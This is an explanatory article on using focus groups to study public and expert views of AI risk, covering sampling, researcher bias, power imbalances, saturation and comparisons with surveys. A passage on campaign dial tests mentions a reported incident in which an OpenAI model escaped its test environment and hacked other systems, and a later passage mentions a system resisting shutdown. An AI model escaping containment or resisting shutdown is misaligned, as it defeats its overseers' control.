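# Focus groups in AI risk research: reflexivity, researcher bias and power between interviewer and participant

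## What is a focus group, and what can it show about AI risk?

A focus group is a moderated discussion among a small group of people, in which their exchanges with one another are part of the data. Market researchers, social scientists, public bodies and political campaigners use focus groups to learn how people think and talk about subjects such as the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). These risks range from lost jobs and invasions of privacy to humans losing control of very capable systems.

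Participants in a focus group question each other, trade anecdotes and comment on each other's views (Kitzinger, 1995). This distinguishes the method from an ordinary group interview, in which a researcher saves time by putting each question to several people in turn. Participants who are friends or colleagues can also compare what someone says with how that person behaves. In Kitzinger's example, a colleague brings up the time a health worker took blood without a glove, an incident an outside interviewer would not have known to ask about.

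### A session from start to finish

Researchers first recruit participants, seldom at random. They decide in advance which kinds of people the study needs, so that the groups cover the range of situations that matter to the question. Busetto, Wick and Gumbinger (2020), in *How to use and assess qualitative research methods*, call this purposive sampling. Most groups have five to eight members who share a relevant trait, such as an occupation. Krueger (2015), in *Overview of Focus Groups*, asks for at least three groups per study so that the analyst can compare them. According to the textbook chapter *Focus Groups*, each group counts as one case, whatever its size. An American Sociological Association task force that held five groups with nearly forty sociologists therefore had five cases.

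Participants then give their consent. In *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (2025), the researchers gave participants an information letter at least 24 hours before each group and obtained consent before it started. The other participants in a group hear everything, which creates a risk that a private interview does not. The moderator can ask everyone to sign a confidentiality form, but such forms have no legal force.

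The moderator leads the group using a topic guide, a prepared list of questions and prompts that usually runs from the general to the specific. The early questions get people talking, and in Krueger's experience the later ones yield the most useful material. Many guides include a stimulus, which is material for participants to react to, such as a scenario, a news story or a campaign message. In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), the stimulus was a series of statements about humanlike AI systems. Participants said whether they agreed, for instance, that such systems bring more or new risks to their work compared with other technologies.

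The discussion lasts between 45 minutes and about two hours. The moderator asks participants to talk to one another and then holds back. Kitzinger advises the moderator to intervene more later on, when they can press the group to explore its disagreements and inconsistencies. A rule of thumb in *Focus Groups* limits the moderator's words to a tenth of the transcript. In one common exercise, the group sorts cards with statements on them into piles, for example by how far members agree with each. The argument over where each card belongs matters more than the final layout.

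An assistant usually runs the recorder and notes what the recording won't capture, such as several people nodding together or one tapping a foot impatiently. Someone then transcribes the recording, giving each speaker a number or pseudonym. The analyst codes the transcript by attaching a short label to each passage, such as "fear of replacement" or "distrust of employer". Kitzinger suggests also labelling interactions between participants, including jokes, changes of mind and deference to someone else's opinion. Ideally, at least two researchers code some of the transcripts separately and compare results.

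The analyst uses the codes to identify themes, which are patterns of meaning across transcripts. Themes are therefore partly the analyst's own work, and another analyst could sort the same codes differently. The team keeps holding focus groups until it reaches saturation, the point at which further groups yield few or no new themes.

### Origins

Focus groups grew out of a worry that interviewers influence what people tell them. In 1931 the social scientist Stuart Rice complained that the questioner takes the lead and may steer people away from the most valuable things they could have said. He warned that an interview may just as easily record the interviewer's preconceptions as the other person's views. Krueger, who quotes the complaint, links it to the open-ended "nondirective" interviewing that spread in the late 1930s and 1940s.

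The sociologists Robert Merton and Paul Lazarsfeld began using that style of questioning with groups. Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, dates the start to 23 November 1941. Lazarsfeld had been using a rigid form of interviewing that relied on leading questions, and that evening Merton demonstrated a looser one. The two then used the "focused interview" to develop wartime programmes, including instructional films. Merton, Marjorie Fiske and Patricia Kendall described the procedure in a 1956 book, *The Focused Interview*, which social scientists largely ignored for three decades.

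Market researchers at first used focus groups more than social scientists did. Lazarsfeld's students and coworkers established the method in advertising, and firms used it to design products and test campaigns, often in rooms with one-way mirrors. Social scientists returned to it in the mid-1980s, some believing that marketers had invented it. Morgan admits making that mistake in print in 1984. In 2020, more than 5,000 articles in a leading social science index referred to focus groups.

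### How it differs from other methods

An interview with one person can explore that person's history and reasons in more depth than a focus group can, but it cannot show what happens to a claim when other people respond to it. A survey puts fixed questions to a large sample and measures how many people choose each answer. In a Delphi panel, experts give anonymous ratings and reasons over several rounds and can revise them after reading each other's. Saeri, Graham and colleagues used this method with 272 AI experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a citizens' assembly, members of the public are given time and expert evidence and asked for joint recommendations, whereas a focus group moderator does not press anyone to agree.

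### Three uses in research on AI risk

Some researchers want to know how the public understands the risks of AI. Stone, in *UK AI Compass Report*, suspected that polls which sort people into the excited and the afraid ask the wrong question. The project combined a representative survey of 2,911 UK adults with five focus groups across the UK's nations and regions, and it describes at least six ways of thinking about AI, each with its own hopes and limits. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, from the same project, reports that 74% believe AI will reduce the number of jobs. Only the survey could supply that figure, but the focus groups can show whether people are thinking of, for example, redundancy at their own firm or a worse start for their children.

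Other studies draw out the reasoning of workers and experts. The researchers on humanlike AI held seven remote sessions with tech workers in October and November 2023, one for each job role and one that mixed the roles. They found that people in the same role had more focused discussions because they shared tasks and difficulties. The privacy study ran one group of legal scholars, social scientists and an industry insider, and four groups of ordinary users. Its guide for the experts asked which features a privacy assistant must have, which would be desirable and which nobody should allow, and asked them to explain why. A checklist could have collected the experts' choices, so the reason to hold a discussion was to hear their explanations.

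Campaigners and the firms they hire use groups to test messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants register their reactions moment by moment while a message plays. The first script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect. But the firm had also changed other parts of the script, and news of the incident had come out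 between the rounds, so the comparison cannot isolate the story's effect.

### Beliefs about a risk, and the risk itself

A focus group gives evidence about people's beliefs, the reasons behind them and the words people use for them. The researchers' material can influence those words. In the second round of the dial tests, participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other science fiction. The new script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, and Engagious acknowledges that this may have prompted the references, so they may not show that films supply the public's picture of dangerous AI.

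A focus group does not show how common a belief is in the population. Suppose that 15 of 21 participants in three groups say AI is moving too fast. The researchers chose those 21 people for particular traits, and each of them heard others speak before answering, so the resulting 71% describes only those participants. Kitzinger generally advises against percentages in focus group reports, although Busetto and colleagues note that qualitative researchers still dispute whether to give counts. A survey is the right tool for measuring how common a belief is. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. That percentage does not show what they think is too fast, or compared with what.

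Merton took a similar view. The sociologist recalled in 1987 that the wartime team had used groups as a source of hypotheses, and that survey research then had to check how common each response was. Morgan considers this requirement old-fashioned because qualitative results can be valuable on their own. That is fair for a study of how people reason, but a claim about what "the public believes" still needs a follow-up survey.

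Krueger warns that participants may also invent plausible answers about subjects they have never encountered, because saying "I don't know" can be embarrassing. In market research, shoppers have said that quality was their first concern when buying food, but researchers who looked in their freezers found that the contents didn't match. Many people have had a chatbot give them a wrong answer, but hardly anyone has experience of an AI system escaping human control, so a confident answer about one may be an opinion formed on the spot. Finding out how much answers would differ in a private interview or a survey requires studies that compare the methods directly.

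A focus group also doesn't measure how large a risk is, because beliefs about AI risk differ too much to settle the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that domain experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, differ by roughly a factor of ten on the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable, so they cannot both be right. More structured methods don't remove the problem. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that such values summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies. The dial tests don't measure the size of the risk either. People's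 horror on hearing about the Hugging Face incident isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is, though the incident itself may be.

Workers and experts can, however, supply arguments and facts that bear on the risk. A security engineer in a group might explain how an AI agent with access to a company's email could leak passwords. Other engineers can then test the explanation, and if it holds up, the test gives reason to take the risk seriously. Agreement from five colleagues in the group adds little, particularly if all six trained at the same firm.

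### Where bias and power come in

A focus group can mislead even as evidence about beliefs. Suppose a think tank that wants stricter rules on AI at work holds a focus group at an insurance company. The personnel office emails the invitation, and six claims handlers who already distrust the new claims software sign up, along with their team leader. Staff who like the software or can't spare the time stay away. This is recruitment bias, a systematic difference between the people who take part and the people the study is meant to describe.

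Researcher bias systematically skews findings towards what the researcher expects or wants. It can enter a focus group through both the questions and the coding. For example, a moderator might open with a news story about redundancies and ask, "What frightens you most about AI?" Both the story and the question are demand cues, meaning they hint to participants which answer the researcher hopes for. An analyst might later code a complaint about slow software as "fear of AI".

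Halfway through the focus group, one of the handlers starts to describe how the software rejects valid claims, then glances at the team leader and changes the subject. The team leader has a say in who keeps their job. The moderator has a different kind of advantage, because they chose the questions and will write the report. Both are examples of power imbalance, which means unequal control over the questions, the setting, the interpretation or the consequences of speaking.

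Reflexivity means that researchers keep examining how they and their setting influence the study, and act on what they find. Busetto and colleagues include how the researchers contacted participants and what background they bring to the work. The think tank's team might realise that a colleague who campaigns against redundancies had picked the news story. It could disclose this in a positionality statement, a published passage describing the authors' background, views or interests that may affect the study. It could also hold another group, with an open first question, no team leader present and an invitation that does not come from the employer. The handler might then finish the sentence about rejected claims, the only remark in the session that someone could check against the company's records.

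## What have focus groups on AI risk found, and would other methods agree?

Focus groups on AI have mostly dealt with uses that participants can picture, such as in hospital scans, medical records or military drones. In three recent studies, one German and two British, participants accepted such uses under certain conditions. They wanted a person to make the final decision when AI would help to diagnose a disease or choose a target. If AI would learn from health records, they wanted limits on who could use the data and consequences for anyone who misused it.

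### What participants accepted

In *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (2026), Karger held seven focus groups with 34 patients. She asked them to imagine that their physician suspected early multiple sclerosis and wanted an MRI scan. All but three would choose a radiology practice that used AI, provided that radiologists still interpreted the images and made the diagnosis. She then described an AI-generated report that pointed to a serious disease, and asked whom they would trust if their physician doubted it. One participant would trust the AI and go ahead with treatment, a minority would trust the physician without reservation, and most would seek a third opinion.

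The patients also feared that busy physicians would accept the AI's results without properly checking them, and that hospitals would use the time saved to see more patients instead of talking to each one for longer. They wanted the physician to make an independent diagnosis, not just check that the AI's answer looked plausible.

Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, held eight online groups with 41 UK adults. Each group discussed three scenarios. Participants were most comfortable with a university cancer project that needed a few specific records. They were more ambivalent about a general research database, and most cautious about a scenario in which a parent had to consent for a child, the data went abroad and a company was involved. Because these three features appeared together, the study could not separate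 their effects.

Participants were most suspicious of companies, but many would accept a company making a profit if patients benefited. NDORMS, the Oxford department behind the study, reports that one woman had many reservations about giving up her data, especially to companies, when she had her "person-hat" on. But she said that with her "patient-hat" on, she would share it with almost anyone who might speed up a treatment for her long-term condition. A survey that allowed her only one answer would have missed one of these views.

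Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues (2024), in *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence*, held four online focus groups with members of the UK public. The abstract gives 20 participants, but the table of group sizes adds up to 21. Participants liked the idea of AI that processes data, disposes of bombs or warns of incoming missiles, but objected to AI that makes lethal decisions without a human. One asked whether the programmer, the person overseeing the drone or the other people in the room would be responsible if an AI system chose to bomb a compound that turned out to be a school. Participants saw human involvement as a safeguard, but they also worried that the people who build such systems pass on their own biases.

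### Who asked the questions

In each study, people who had helped to design the research also moderated the groups.

| Study | Fieldwork | Moderators | Recruitment | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger | November 2022 to June 2023, in person | The author, a psychologist | Patient organisations, self-help groups, social media, flyers | €100 |
| Kuo and colleagues | May to July 2024, online | A clinician-researcher and two public partners | A national registry of research volunteers, the department's social media | £25 |
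| Hadlington and colleagues | May 2022, online | Two of the authors | Three university databases of research participants, social media | £10 voucher |

The samples lean towards people who are well educated or already involved in research. Of the 34 German patients, 30 had the school qualification that gives access to university, and the sample scored fairly high on a scale of affinity for technology. In the health-data study, 30 of the 41 participants had a chronic condition and 25 had a degree. The defence study has no group for people aged 41 to 50, and its group numbers skip from 2 to 4 without explanation.

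The authors disclose different things about themselves. Karger gives her profession and experience, says she had no earlier relationship with the participants, and calls her role as moderator neutral. She also helped to write the funding application, analysed the transcripts and wrote the article. A second coder, who had also helped to recruit and organise the groups, reached good agreement with her (a kappa of 0.73, which corrects for chance). Their agreement shows that two members of one team applied the categories in a similar way, but not whether the moderator's questions or manner influenced the answers. Karger's discussion of limitations covers the participants' education and self-selection, but not her own influence.

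Kuo and colleagues disclose more, listing the professions of the whole team and including a reflexivity statement from each author in a supplement. The two public partners, members of the public who help to design and run research, also took part in the analysis. The moderators told each group who they were and what role they had. This was honest, but it may also have acted as a demand cue, because participants who described universities as more trustworthy than companies were speaking to a university team. Earlier studies in the UK, Canada and the US also found that people trusted universities more than companies, but any study run by a university gives participants the same cue.

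Hadlington and colleagues acknowledge that subjectivity can bias this kind of analysis, so they had four researchers examine the themes. According to Nottingham Trent University's *Public perceptions of AI use in military contexts*, the project was a £91,000 commission and led to two internal reports for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a part of the UK Ministry of Defence with a stake in the subject. One author works at Dstl. Their article names the funding scheme and declares no competing financial interests.

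Participants thought of AI as a machine that works within limits people set, and they wanted people to supervise it. The authors say participants missed the purpose of AI in defence, citing a US advisory board's definition under which such systems can work without much human oversight. But wanting oversight is a preference, so a definition cannot show that it is mistaken. The authors also see conspiratorial thinking in remarks that the public learns about military AI years late or only through leaks. Another analyst might have coded the same remarks as ordinary doubts about military secrecy.

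### How the findings compare with surveys

The Health Foundation, a think tank, surveyed 7,201 people in June and July 2024, while the UK health-data groups were still meeting. Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Most people support sharing personal data to develop AI in healthcare* reports that 29% were happy to share any of their health data to develop AI for the National Health Service, 46% would share some and 25% would share none. Digital Health's *Most people open to sharing health data to develop AI* (2024) adds that 59% would share data about their eye health and 57% about long-term illnesses.

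Both methods found widespread but conditional support. The groups help explain the 46%, because participants distinguished between a broken bone and a psychiatric diagnosis, or between a university and a company. They are much weaker evidence about the 25%. Most people who refuse to share any health data are unlikely to join a registry of research volunteers, so a study that recruits from one will probably include too few of them.

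Surveys and focus groups on radiology have broadly similar findings. Karger cites an online survey by Jutzi and colleagues on diagnosing skin tumours, in which 94% of patients favoured AI as a support for the physician. In a mammography study by Ozcan and colleagues, 71% preferred AI as a second opinion. However, 41% of patients in the skin study supported AI working alone, compared with 4% in the mammography study. The studies differ in condition, wording and sample, so neither percentage is a fixed standard for checking a focus group's findings.

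The defence findings also resemble earlier survey results. Hadlington and colleagues cite Schepman and Rodway, who found that people were more comfortable with AI that analyses large amounts of data than with AI that performs surgery or drives a car. But the defence groups met in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, and most of the German groups met within the following year or so. Neither study can show what the same people would say in late 2026, when many of them may have used AI at work or at home.

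### Few groups on catastrophic risk

A short search turned up few focus groups devoted to catastrophic or existential risk, the possibility that AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends its control over its own future. The dial tests with American liberals and conservatives come close, but they were meant to improve a message. In the defence study, some participants hoped that AI would not "go rogue" and a few imagined it starting a nuclear war by mistake. Such stories came up less often than the researchers had expected from the literature. This is only weak evidence that participants weren't worried, because the topic guide covered defence, trust and acceptable uses, but not human extinction.

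When asked directly in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. A direct question can prompt a concern that respondents would not have raised, just as people discussing drones may not mention a concern they have. The poll also doesn't show whether respondents were picturing a system that resists being switched off or a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus, which would call for different policies.

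Other researchers have measured how people react to arguments about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about perceived risk, confidence and priorities before and after the event. It notes that little earlier work had examined how audiences assess such arguments. This design can detect a change of mind, although people who go to hear that speaker are hardly representative of the public. The design cannot easily show which argument changed a listener's mind, or whether the listener would still defend the new view to a sceptical friend.

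Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi studied the common worry that apocalyptic warnings about AI distract people from present harms. The University of Zurich reports that people who encountered these warnings remained alert to existing problems. A focus group could not have tested this well, since it has no comparison group that never heard the warning. It could show how people connect the two kinds of risk when they talk, for example whether today's chatbot errors make them fear more powerful systems or doubt that such systems will ever work.

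### Comments, discussion boards and groups at one university

The comparisons so far have been between one team's focus groups and another team's survey. In *Methodological Variation in Studying Staff and Student Perceptions of AI*, Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026) collected several kinds of material at Ulster University in Northern Ireland. They gathered 292 comments written at the end of a questionnaire, and posts by 178 contributors to an online discussion board. They also held three focus groups with 11 people in all: four students and researchers without teaching duties, three teaching staff and four support staff.

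The team scored the sentiment of each written comment as −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or +1 (positive), once with a language model and once by hand. They also made word clouds from the written material to show which words people used most. For the focus groups, a model labelled each remark as supporting AI, opposing it or neutral, and the researchers separately looked for themes.

| Material | Analysis | How students and staff compared |
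|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire comments | Sentiment | No significant difference between any two groups |
| Discussion board | Sentiment | No significant difference |
| Questionnaire comments and discussion board | Word clouds | Both used "tool" and "work" most; in the questionnaire, students' next word was "coursework" and staff's was "training" |
| Focus groups | Stance of each remark | Mostly neutral; students more supportive, staff more critical |
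| Focus groups | Themes | Both found AI useful and wanted guidance; teaching staff worried about cheating and laziness, students about false accusations |

Students and staff had similar sentiment scores for AI, but the themes suggest that lecturers and students were worried about different things. Both findings can be true, because a score records how positive someone is but not what they are positive about. One geography student disliked AI text generators on ethical grounds but saw great potential in AI for mapping. This comment received a hand score of 0, the same as a comment with no opinion. The average scores for both students and staff were close to 0, even though most comments were clearly positive or negative.

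The questionnaire and focus group results also agree more than the contrast suggests. In the hand-scored questionnaire comments, undergraduates and taught postgraduates averaged 0.05 and non-teaching staff 0.00, while teaching staff averaged −0.16. In the focus groups, support staff were also about as positive as the students, and teaching staff were more divided. The difference therefore seems to be between people who teach and most other people at the university, and grouping all staff together hides it. With comments from only 31 teaching staff, a statistical test could easily miss a gap of this size, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the groups agree.

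The small focus groups limit the study more, because there was only one for each kind of participant. Only three lecturers took part, so a single absence might have changed the findings about teaching staff. The stance analysis counts remarks, which gives a talkative participant more weight than a quiet one. The written material also has gaps. Another 456 people left the optional comment box empty, and the published counts of discussion board entries, 114 from students and 14 from staff, don't add up to the stated total of 160.

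Gerard and colleagues conclude that the groups brought out deeper ambivalence than the written comments did. That is plausible, since a moderator can ask what someone means. But the team analysed the written and spoken material differently, so either the group discussion or the analysis could explain the difference. A better test would randomly assign people to one method and analyse all the answers the same way.

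### Do people reveal more in a group or alone?

In 2017, Guest and colleagues compared individual interviews with focus groups, on health instead of AI. *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, written by a colleague of theirs at FHI 360, describes the design. The researchers recruited 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, and randomly assigned 40 to individual interviews and the other 310 to one of 40 focus groups. The same woman led every session and used the same 13 questions.

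One question was about the most common health problems in the local African American community. The groups produced 32 distinct answers and the interviews 31. Of the 36 answers in the combined list, 27 came up in both formats, five only in groups and four only in interviews. The two methods did equally well per session.

Interviews produced 0.78 distinct answers per man, against 0.10 in the groups. This difference is less informative about efficiency than it seems, because there are only so many common health problems and later participants mostly repeat what earlier ones have said. Interviewing all 310 men would not have produced 242 distinct answers.

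The researchers also counted how often men revealed something sensitive about themselves without being asked. Ten kinds of sensitive information came up, all more often in the groups than in the interviews, and the difference was statistically significant for four. Men disclosed mental illness in 15 groups and 6 interviews. Readers often take these results as evidence that people open up more in groups.

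But a group of eight has eight people who might disclose something, and an interview has one. A short calculation takes this into account. Six disclosures in 40 interviews is a rate of 15%. Suppose that each man in a group would disclose at the same rate. The chance that all eight stay silent is 0.85 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 27%, which leaves a 73% chance of at least one disclosure. For a group of seven, the chance is 68%. If the 310 men formed 30 groups of eight and 10 groups of seven, the expected number of groups with a disclosure is

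30 × 0.73 + 10 × 0.68 ≈ 29.

The actual number was 15, about half as many. A disclosure rate of roughly 6% per man would produce that number. On this calculation, the men were less likely to disclose mental illness in a group than alone. If the reported "15 times" refers to individual disclosures and several came from the same group, the gap is even wider.

The calculation assumes that each man is as likely to speak in a group as alone, and that the men decide independently. Neither assumption is realistic. Eight men sharing a session each have much less time to talk, so some may have stayed silent only because the discussion moved on. They also react to each other. FHI 360 suggests that once one man shares something personal, others may find it easier to do so. This could increase the number of disclosures within a group, but it can't explain why so few groups had a first one. The interview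 rate is also uncertain because it is based on six men. A true rate of 7% would be compatible with the interviews and would predict disclosures in about 17 groups, close to what the researchers found.

So the experiment doesn't show that groups make individuals more open, and it is too small to prove the opposite. It does show that a researcher who can run 40 sessions is likely to hear about mental illness in more of them if they are focus groups. The moderator was white, and a Black man alone with her may have felt less at ease than he would among other Black men, so a different interviewer might have heard more disclosures in the interviews.

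Kruger and Rodgers randomly assigned female undergraduates to discuss body image either alone with an interviewer (32 women) or in a focus group (33 women). The women in interviews disclosed more personal thoughts and feelings and rated the atmosphere of their sessions more highly. The two formats had almost the same number of people, so the focus groups did not benefit from having more people who could speak up. With the usual five to eight members per group, though, the 33 women would have formed only four to seven groups, so one awkward session could have noticeably lowered the focus group average.

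The difference in subject may matter, because a student who talks about her body in front of other students may expect them to compare themselves with her. But talk about AI can be just as personal. In one of the UK health-data groups, a participant with bipolar disorder told the others that people had used the diagnosis against them, which was why they feared commercial use of their records. People do make such disclosures in groups, then, but the transcript can't show how many other participants had a similar reason and kept it to themselves. The same problem would arise in a group of employees if some were secretly using a chatbot that their employer had banned.

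### Breadth, agreement and cost

Woudstra, Tummers and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices*, compared focus groups, interviews and a survey with open text boxes as ways to evaluate a new device that removes blood from the brain after a stroke. The team invited patients, relatives, health professionals and policy experts, and randomly assigned each person to one method.

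| Method | Participants | Themes | Found only with this method | Researcher hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus groups | 18 | 34 | 4 | 95 |
| Interviews | 17 | 58 | 19 | 315 |
| Survey | 43 | 42 | 9 | 81 |

Interviews covered the widest range of themes but took more than three times as much work as the focus groups. Several of the themes that came up only in interviews concerned the next clinical trial, such as which patients it should include. The survey yielded the most themes per hour of work and the interviews the fewest, but a team designing a trial may gladly do the extra work to hear an objection that nobody else would have raised.

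The gap in themes partly reflects how much conversation each method produced. The five focus groups lasted 45 minutes each, less than four hours altogether. The researchers invited interviewees back for a second round, which brought the number of interviews to 28, most of them about an hour long. The researcher who conducted every interview also coded all the material. Colleagues discussed the codes, but a person who has spent months on the interviews may notice finer distinctions in them than in a focus group that someone else moderated.

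The groups produced more open agreement than the interviews. In the groups' second round, which mixed patients with professionals and policy experts, expressions of agreement made up 18% of what people did in the conversation and expressions of support another 8%. In the interviews, almost everything was a question, an answer or an elaboration. The agreement may mean that the groups found common ground, or that participants were being polite to one another.

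Interviewers can also pass arguments between participants. In the second round, the interviewer presented each person with anonymous views from other participants and asked for a response, so a patient could answer a surgeon's argument without contradicting the surgeon in person. More than one kind of participant addressed 58% of the themes in that round, compared with 35% in the mixed focus groups.

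In the AI studies, too, each participant had little time to speak. With silent moderators and equal turns, each of Karger's patients would have had about 25 minutes, each person in the health-data groups 18, and each person in the defence groups at most 12. Individual interviews with the same people would probably have raised more concerns, and perhaps more private ones, but participants could not have disagreed with each other directly. Some of Karger's patients argued that nobody needs to understand how an AI system reaches a diagnosis as long as it is accurate. About as many others heard this argument and were not convinced, because they wanted to be able to trace a mistake and know who was responsible for it.

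## Who ends up in the room?

Karger's patients debated whether a diagnosis must be traceable because people on both sides came to the sessions. If everyone who wanted to trace mistakes had stayed at home, the transcripts would have included only patients who cared solely about accuracy, and readers could not have told that anyone was missing. The recruitment method largely determines who hears about a study, and interest, free time and confidence then determine which of those people come.

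### Recruitment routes

An open advert invites anyone who sees it. To find people with diabetes, Frimpong, Granados and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for Designing a Digital Health Tool for Blindness Prevention*, put up flyers in eye clinics, doctors' offices, restaurants, churches and recreation centres around New Haven in the United States. They also relied on word of mouth and on people who had shown interest in earlier studies. Participants needed fluent English and reliable transport. Of the 24 people who signed up, 19 came. The project aimed to help people who miss their eye screening, but a flyer in an eye clinic mostly reaches people who already go to one. An advert about AI has a similar weakness, because the people most likely to read it already have an opinion about AI.

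Commercial panels are lists of people who have agreed to answer questions for money. A panel company can find eight lorry drivers over 50 within days, which a flyer is unlikely to do. But panel members all have an internet connection and time to spare, and experienced ones may learn which answers to the screening questions get them a place. In online studies, some may have a chatbot write their answers. The topic also still influences who takes part, even when people are paid. Keusch, in *The role of topic interest and topic salience*, cites a German study in which 92% of 2,000 respondents said an interesting topic was an important or very important reason to take part in a survey.

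In snowballing, participants bring in people they know. This helps researchers reach people who appear on no list, such as employees who secretly use a banned chatbot, because a friend can vouch for the researcher. The drawback is that friends tend to resemble each other. *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* used snowballing at the law faculty of a Dutch university to find 26 potential users of a hypothetical assistant that would make privacy decisions for people, such as whether to accept cookies. Eleven of the 26 had taken a course in data protection law.

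Some of these users doubted whether consent that software gives on a person's behalf is valid under the EU's data protection regulation. Participants also noted that an assistant using biometric data might count as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. Few people without specialist knowledge would have raised either point. The expert group came from a workshop that the authors had organised, and eight of its 12 members worked in law (the abstract gives the total as 11).

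The article notes that many of the participants' concerns match those in the scholarly literature, and concludes that researchers and users share them. Some of that match was likely from the start because the users came from a law faculty. The authors list the small number of experts, their similar backgrounds and the EU setting as limitations, but not where the users came from. The list of concerns is still useful to a designer, because the legal problems are real regardless of who noticed them, but it is weak evidence about what ordinary users worry about.

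Researchers often need an employer's help to reach workers, which makes the employer a gatekeeper who can influence the sample without meaning to. A manager who has to find eight volunteers may think first of articulate staff who get on well with the new software, and a busy department may release only the people it can spare. Staff may also assume that the manager knows who went. Researchers can instead recruit through a trade union, but members who answer a union's email about AI may be the ones with a grievance. A team that recruits one group through each route can at least see whether the accounts differ.

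Researchers who sample purposively often set quotas, such as eight people under 35 and eight over 55, with half of each group lacking a degree. Recruiters then fill the places through one or more of the other routes. The quotas guarantee variety in age and education but not in other traits, so a recruiter who fills every place from one panel still gets only the kinds of people who join panels.

### Self-selection in numbers

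Suppose 30% of a population is very worried about AI. These people accept an invitation to discuss it 6% of the time, and everyone else accepts 2% of the time. A research team sends out 1,000 invitations.

| | Invited | Acceptance rate | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 300 | 6% | 18 |
| Everyone else | 700 | 2% | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3.2% | 32 |

The very worried make up 18 of the 32 participants, or about 56%, almost twice their share of the population. If the team splits the participants into four groups of eight, each group will have an average of four to five very worried members, compared with two or three in a group drawn at random from the population. The other members would therefore hear far more worry than they normally would among eight people.

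Sending more invitations would not help. With 10,000 invitations, the team would have 320 participants, and 56% would still be very worried, because the result depends only on the ratio between the two acceptance rates. Quotas for age or sex would not help much either. If worried women and worried men are both three times as likely to accept as other people of their sex, a sample with equal numbers of women and men would still overrepresent worried people in both groups.

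The threefold difference is invented, but survey researchers have repeatedly found that people interested in a topic are more likely to respond. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* tested this idea and a possible remedy, paying participants in order to attract people who don't care about the subject. Suppose a good fee leaves the acceptance rate of the very worried at 6% but raises everyone else's from 2% to 4%. The team would then have 18 very worried participants and 28 others, so the share of the very worried would fall to 39%.

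Self-selection can favour people who are worried about AI, but an invitation to "help shape the future of AI" might attract enthusiasts instead. Either way, the study misses people who are indifferent. Their absence matters because a campaign or a government may need to know why many people are unmoved by a warning.

A vaguer invitation, such as one to discuss "technology in everyday life", should reduce the effect. The team must still tell participants the subject before they consent, but it can wait until they have volunteered and then count how many drop out. It can also ask volunteers a question from a national poll, such as the one in which 64% of Americans said that AI is developing too fast. If 90% of the volunteers agree, the team knows that they are unrepresentative and can reserve places for people who don't.

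### Coverage and saturation

A purposive sample doesn't have to resemble the population, but it does have to include each kind of person likely to have distinct reasons for their views. To learn how an AI system might harm hospital patients, a researcher might recruit a night nurse, an IT manager and someone who has received a wrong diagnosis, although none is typical of the public. A sample of 32 lawyers probably wouldn't be varied enough, but a sample of 32 people in which 56% are very worried still could be, since it includes 14 others.

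Most researchers who explain how many groups they held cite saturation. *How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?* (Guest, Namey and McKenna, 2017) measured how many groups it took to reach saturation, using the 40 groups of African American men from the Durham experiment. More than 80% of all themes came up within two to three groups, and 90% within three to six. Three groups were enough to find all of the most common themes. The first group alone produced 64% of all themes, according to *What Influences Saturation?* (Hennink, Kaiser and Weber, 2019). The pattern stayed the same when Guest's team analysed the groups in random order.

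Later findings are broadly similar. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022) reviewed 23 articles. Those that used real data found saturation after four to eight focus groups or nine to 17 interviews, particularly where the participants were alike and the study had a narrow aim.

Guest and colleagues calculated these percentages from the themes that came up in the 40 groups, all of which consisted of African American men in one city, so a concern that none of the 310 men raised didn't count as missing. Similarly, four groups of law students might reach saturation without anyone mentioning what happens to a driver whose employer buys self-driving lorries. FHI 360's *Riddle me this* accordingly recommends three to six groups for each sub-population, not for the study as a whole. A team that wants to know how nurses, drivers, office workers and unemployed people think about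 AI would need 12 to 24 groups.

Hennink and colleagues also distinguish between identifying an issue and understanding it. They analysed ten focus groups on diabetes prevention with South Asian adults in Atlanta, divided by age and sex. Four groups were enough to identify the range of issues, but not to understand them fully. Within each combination of age and sex, one group was enough to identify the issues, a second gave a more complete understanding, and further groups added little. In a study of AI at work, the first group might mention job losses and the second might explain that older staff are mainly afraid for their pensions. DePaulo, in *The risk of missing something important*, reports similar advice from market research to hold at least two groups per segment, because any one group may be unusual.

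Research on AI risk may need more groups than these figures suggest. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* concludes that a study may need a larger sample when participants know less about the subject or the questions are less structured. Both conditions often apply when members of the public discuss the loss of human control over AI.

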